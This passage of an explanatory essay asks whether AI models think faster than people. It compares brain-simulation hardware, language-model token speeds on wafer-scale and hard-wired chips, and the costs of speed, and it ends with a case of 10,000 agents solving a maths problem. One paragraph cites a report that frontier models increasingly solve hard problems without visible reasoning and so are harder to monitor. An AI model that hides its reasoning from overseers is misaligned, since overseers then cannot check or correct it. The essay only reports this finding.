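| Microcircuit, SpiNNaker | 77,000 | 300 million | Simple | 1 | 10 ms | 580 W |
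| Macaque visual areas, 32 graphics chips | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Simple | 0.07 | 150 ms | – |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 0.03 | 320 ms | about 30 MW for the full machine |

Larger networks have generally run slower. The simulated mouse cortex had about 11,000 times as many synapses as the network on the wafer and ran 320,000 times slower. But its neurons were also far more detailed, and it ran on a very different machine, so size can't account for the whole difference.

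The fastest full-size microcircuit would have to run about 44,000 times faster to reach a million times human speed. At the Graphcore chips' 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, simulating a brain with 100 trillion events a second would need 1.3 megawatts at human speed and 1.3 terawatts at a million times that speed.

### What the machines were built for

Most of these machines could have been faster if speed had been the goal. SpiNNaker's designers aimed for real-time simulation, and so did Ye, who hopes to connect the simulated fly to sensors and robots. Graphics chips and Graphcore's chips are designed for other work.

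neuroAIx is an exception, but even its designers weren't trying to get anywhere near a million. According to *Building on models*, the project began after neuroscientists said they needed simulations faster than real time, to study slow changes in synapses and to try out many versions of a model. A speed-up of 100 would be very useful for this, since a day of brain time would take 14 minutes.

neuroAIx also uses old chips, made with a 28-nanometre process from around 2010. Senk and colleagues found that on ordinary processors and graphics chips, the microcircuit's speed has risen with the square of the reduction in process size, so halving the size makes it four times faster. If neuroAIx followed the same rule, a process of about 12.5 nanometres would let it run at 100 times real time. Manufacturers have used smaller processes for years, and Senk and colleagues think this speed is plausible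 if communication between the chips is fast enough.

The rule can't hold up to a millionfold speedup, because that would require a process size of about 0.125 nanometres, smaller than a silicon atom. Reaching that speed would take a different design, perhaps with a separate circuit for every neuron, as in BrainScaleS.

The BrainScaleS wafer already has a machine step of 1 microsecond, the time Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the work of one spike, although its neurons are very simple. At 43 million synapses per wafer, a whole brain with 100 trillion synapses would need about 2.3 million wafers, which would cover a square 270 metres on a side. Light in fibre takes 1.35 microseconds to travel that far, but a 10-millisecond biological delay lasts only 1 microsecond at a speed-up of 10,000, so signals crossing the machine would arrive slightly late. A newer manufacturing process would make the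 machine much smaller, though analog capacitors don't shrink as readily as transistors.

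## Do today's language models think faster than people?

The simulated networks don't think, so their speeds can't show how fast an electronic mind would be. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are a better test because they solve problems that people have to think about. They run on chips with clocks of one or two gigahertz, so Bostrom's switching ratio would make them about ten million times faster than people. They write faster than people, but by a much smaller factor.

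### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. To choose the next token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and runs them through a stack of layers, often 60 to 100 in a large model. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of stored numbers, called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token, and the model picks one.

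The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again. It can't begin the next pass early, because the first layer needs that token as input. A 100-layer model therefore has to run 100,000 layer computations one after another to write a 1,000-token answer. When it reads a question, though, all the tokens already exist, so it can process them side by side.

Speculative decoding, which *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists as an option for a large Chinese model, partly avoids the wait. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, then the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps them up to the first mistake. This saves much time only when the text is predictable.

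### Erdil's 2024 argument

Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses this chain of layers to argue that clock rates are a very poor guide to thinking speed. Its example is NVIDIA's A100 chip, whose clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second. No useful piece of a model's work fits into one tick, or cycle. Reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the shared cache takes 200 to 350. Because of these delays and the time needed to start a program on the chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles.

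A multiplication that small leaves most of the chip idle. Erdil estimates that one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in a row in each, which makes 200 in all:

**200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token**

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model produces 50 tokens a second, and the chip runs through about 28 million clock cycles for each one. The chip can work on many people's requests during those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't produce the tokens for any single request sooner.

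The 100 microseconds assumes efficient use of the chip, though, and someone willing to waste most of its capacity could go faster. At Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. The limit set by hardware delays is therefore about 22 times faster than the one set by efficiency.

### Speeds in late 2026

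Ordinary services still run close to the first limit. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, a comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 75 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5 produces 53, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.

As with brain simulations on graphics chips, the main reason is the time spent fetching data from separate memory chips. A language model has to fetch weights for every token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each one, and at one byte per weight, a B200 chip would need about 6 milliseconds just to read them. Several chips can share the reading, but Cerebras (2026) points out that they must then synchronise at the end of every layer. Each added chip makes that step slower and saves less time than the one before, so past some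 point adding chips makes the model slower.

Cerebras avoids most of this by keeping the weights in memory on its wafer-sized chips. Each wafer holds one or two whole layers of a model and passes only its results to the next wafer. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol this way at up to 750 tokens a second, ten times the speed that Artificial Analysis measured on the standard service. Only selected customers had access at first. Cerebras uses the same weights at the same precision as the standard service, so the gain comes entirely from the hardware.

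Open models have public designs, so their time per layer can be calculated. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains how Cerebras would run Kimi K3, a Chinese model with nearly 3 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, or 16 gigabytes per layer. The 93 layers fit on 59 wafers, and models of this size run at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second or more.

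Taalas, a chip start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so each chip can run only one model, apart from small adjustments. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that a Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens a second.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Layers | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's efficient A100 (2024) | 50 | 100 | 200 µs |
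| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 61 | 17 µs |
| Kimi K3, Cerebras | 1,000 to 2,000 | 93 | 5 to 11 µs |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Cerebras CS-4 | 4,400 | 36 | 6 µs |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas | 17,000 | 32 | 1.8 µs |

Artificial Analysis measured the speed for Kimi K2.6. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this is 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest provider using graphics chips. The layer count for K2.6 is that of its close relative K2.5, which LMSYS (2026) gives. Benzinga's *NVDA Rival Cerebras Unveils New AI System* (2026) reports the GPT-OSS figure, which is a company benchmark. All the times assume one token per forward pass. If speculative decoding yielded two tokens per pass on average, the true time per layer would be twice as long.

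Erdil's figure of 100 microseconds for one multiplication no longer holds on such machines, which finish whole layers in a fraction of that time. The Taalas chip also beats the minimum of 4.5 microseconds. A layer contains at least two multiplications in a row, so the chip must do each in less than a microsecond. But memory delays on graphics chips haven't improved, and the fast machines are fast because they don't use separate memory for the weights. They must also still finish one token before starting the next. Even on the Taalas chip, a layer takes as much time as 1,800 cycles of a 1 GHz clock.

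Most of this change came soon after Erdil wrote. In *Cerebras Inference*, Willison (2024) got 1,833 tokens a second from the same small Llama model seven months later. By the end of that year, Cerebras had run a model with 405 billion weights at 969 tokens a second. The top speed for the largest open models has risen little since then, but those models are now about seven times larger.

The links between wafers may become the next limit. Chieng gives about 2 microseconds for each hop, so a token that visits 59 wafers spends about 0.12 milliseconds travelling. At 2,000 tokens a second, that is about a quarter of the 0.5 milliseconds available for each token. Even if everything else were instant, the hops would limit Kimi K3 to about 8,500 tokens a second.

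If a layer does as much as one 10-millisecond stage of processing in the cortex, Kimi K3 on wafers would be roughly 900 to 1,900 times faster than a brain, and the small Llama on its own chip about 5,400 times faster. Little supports this assumption beyond the rough similarity between the depth of early vision networks and the number of stages in human vision.

### How fast do people use words?

People speak English at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, and read silently at about 240 a minute, or 4 a second. A good typist manages 120 a minute. At three-quarters of a word per token, the rates compare like this:

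| Model and service | Words per second | Compared with speaking | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 56 | 22 times faster | 14 times faster |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 560 | 225 times faster | 140 times faster |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas | 12,750 | 5,100 times faster | 3,200 times faster |

Fifty tokens a second is about nine times faster than people read, though Erdil described it as not too far from human reading speed. In a later comment, Erdil converted it to 20 words a second and compared that with one word a second for a person typing quickly.

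Models are much less impressive at starting to reply. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) puts the usual wait for a first token at about half a second, whereas people in conversation switch turns five to ten times a second. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* (November 2026) lists a small model that begins its answer in 0.19 seconds, but a model that reasons before it answers may take far longer.

### What is a token worth?

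Words per second would measure thinking speed only if every word took the same amount of thought. Otherwise, a person reciting the alphabet would count as thinking faster than one doing algebra. The estimate of 10 bits a second for human behaviour has the same weakness.

Models also differ in how much computation they use per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about six times as many weights per token as Llama 3.1 8B. The Taalas chip produces tokens about 220 times faster than DeepSeek's service but performs only about 36 times as many multiplications per second for each user.

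Leading models usually write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which gives them more serial depth. In one forward pass, Kimi K3 can do at most 93 layers of work in a row. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can build on it. But the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Such a model gets more done per pass and needs fewer tokens, so it can think faster without writing faster.

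The time a model takes to finish a task is a better measure of speed than its token rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated timings for tasks that involve operating a computer. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes and scored 65.7 percent, so Astra was nearly twice as fast.

Whole tasks also speed up less than token generation does. OpenAI advertises Ultrafast as up to 14 times faster than its standard service, but Cerebras found that Ultrafast finished a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times faster, and questions from a difficult academic exam 6.9 times faster. Amdahl's law roughly explains the gap. If tokens arrived 14 times faster throughout, producing them took about 88 percent of the original time on the professional tasks. The other 12 percent was spent on things like running programs and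 waiting for web pages. Even if producing tokens took no time, those tasks would then finish only about nine times faster.

### What does speed cost?

A provider can read a weight from memory once and use it for many customers' requests before reading the next. Larger batches of requests make each token cheaper, but every customer waits longer. Providers that use wafers face the same choice. While one wafer works on a customer's token, the other 58 work on different requests, and each can process a small group of requests together. Chieng notes that smaller groups make each request faster, while larger ones raise total throughput.

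Serving each user faster reduces total throughput, by an amount that depends heavily on the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* compares a recent NVIDIA rack with the older H100. The newer system has 20 times the throughput when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times at 120 tokens a second, because the H100 loses efficiency sooner as speed rises.

Customers pay more for faster output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $40 per million output tokens and a price of $80 for up to 2.5 times the speed. If the standard speed is about 60 tokens a second, the fast mode would produce up to about 150, and a year of continuous output at that rate would cost about $380,000. The premium was larger in February 2026, when the prices Willison lists for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that its fast mode cost six times as much as the standard one.

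A provider can also give up some quality for speed. Small models are quick partly because they have fewer layers to run in sequence. Taalas also stored its Llama's weights at only 3 or 6 bits each, which Bajic says made the answers somewhat worse. Larger models need not be slow on such hardware, though. *Taalas HC1* reports that a simulated multi-chip version of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, ran at about 12,000 tokens a second. Cerebras (2026) expects its new CS-4 system to exceed 1,000 tokens a second on models with over 10 trillion weights, though it extrapolated that figure from its own tests.

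### Latency or throughput?

Erdil thinks people should compare total computing power instead of clock rates. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as one H100, and that a forward pass of a leading 2024 model takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations. Hardware with the brain's computing power could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, far above the 50 that users got. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. They were better at parallel work because companies could run them on many chips at once.

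On this view, AI would become faster than humanity in an important sense once all the world's AI systems together did far more operations per second than all human brains. For 8 billion people, the threshold is about 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second.

Erdil also had a good reply to a reader who calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a developer writes. That comparison ignores the quality of the output, and by the same standard a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than the older GPT-3.5, but Erdil considered it the faster thinker on any task of real difficulty.

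Several participants in the discussion objected to using throughput instead, partly because any figure for the brain's operations per second is a guess about what happens inside it. Another participant proposed comparing people and machines on the hardest tasks both can do, and estimated that the language models of 2024 worked at 10 to 100 times human speed by that standard.

Erdil's example arguably favours the second proposal. If GPT-4 thinks faster than GPT-3.5 because it reaches a good answer sooner, the relevant quantity is latency, the time from question to answer. A thousand copies of a model, each running at 50 tokens a second, have the same total throughput as one copy running at 50,000. But a sequence of a million tokens, each dependent on the ones before it, would take the fast copy 20 seconds and the slow copies more than five hours.

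This difference is why *LLMs can be faster* treats low latency as important for judging future AI. Even if AI systems never become much more intelligent than people, they could become much faster, since no law of nature limits thought to human speed. Demonstrations with small, fast models give some sense of what that would be like.

The participants agreed more on the forecast than on the measure. One expected that an AI would someday do everything a start-up founder does, from researching tax law to redesigning a product, 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except when it had to wait for others. Erdil found the claim too loosely defined to judge, but thought any such speedup would come from more throughput or better software, not lower latency. The Ultrafast service is evidence against ruling out lower latency, because it cut the time for whole tasks by a factor of about six with the same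 model by making each token arrive sooner.

### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

A striking case of fast machine thinking in 2026 depended on running many copies of a model as well as on speed. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can use tools and work through a long task by itself.

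Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. Dividing those decades by 88 hours would not show how much faster the agents think, because the result also depends on skill and on the number of workers. Together, the agents put in 880,000 hours, or 100 years of continuous work, but no single agent worked for more than 88 hours.

OpenAI's agents may not have run at the same speed as its public services. If they did, at about 75 tokens a second, each could have written at most 24 million tokens in sequence. A person speaking without a break would take about 83 days to say that much. The agents probably wrote less, since agents also spend time running programs and waiting for results.

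The case does put an upper limit on how much sequential work the solution needed, because the chain of ideas that led to the proof fitted into 88 hours at the agents' speed. That limit may be too low if some of the ideas came from outside. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

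The same work would take one agent up to a century. It might take much less, because the 10,000 agents probably duplicated some of each other's efforts and because one agent might happen to find the right approach early. To be sure of matching the group's 88 hours, it would have to run 10,000 times faster, at 750,000 tokens a second. That is 1,000 times the top speed of Ultrafast and 44 times that of the small Llama on the Taalas chip.
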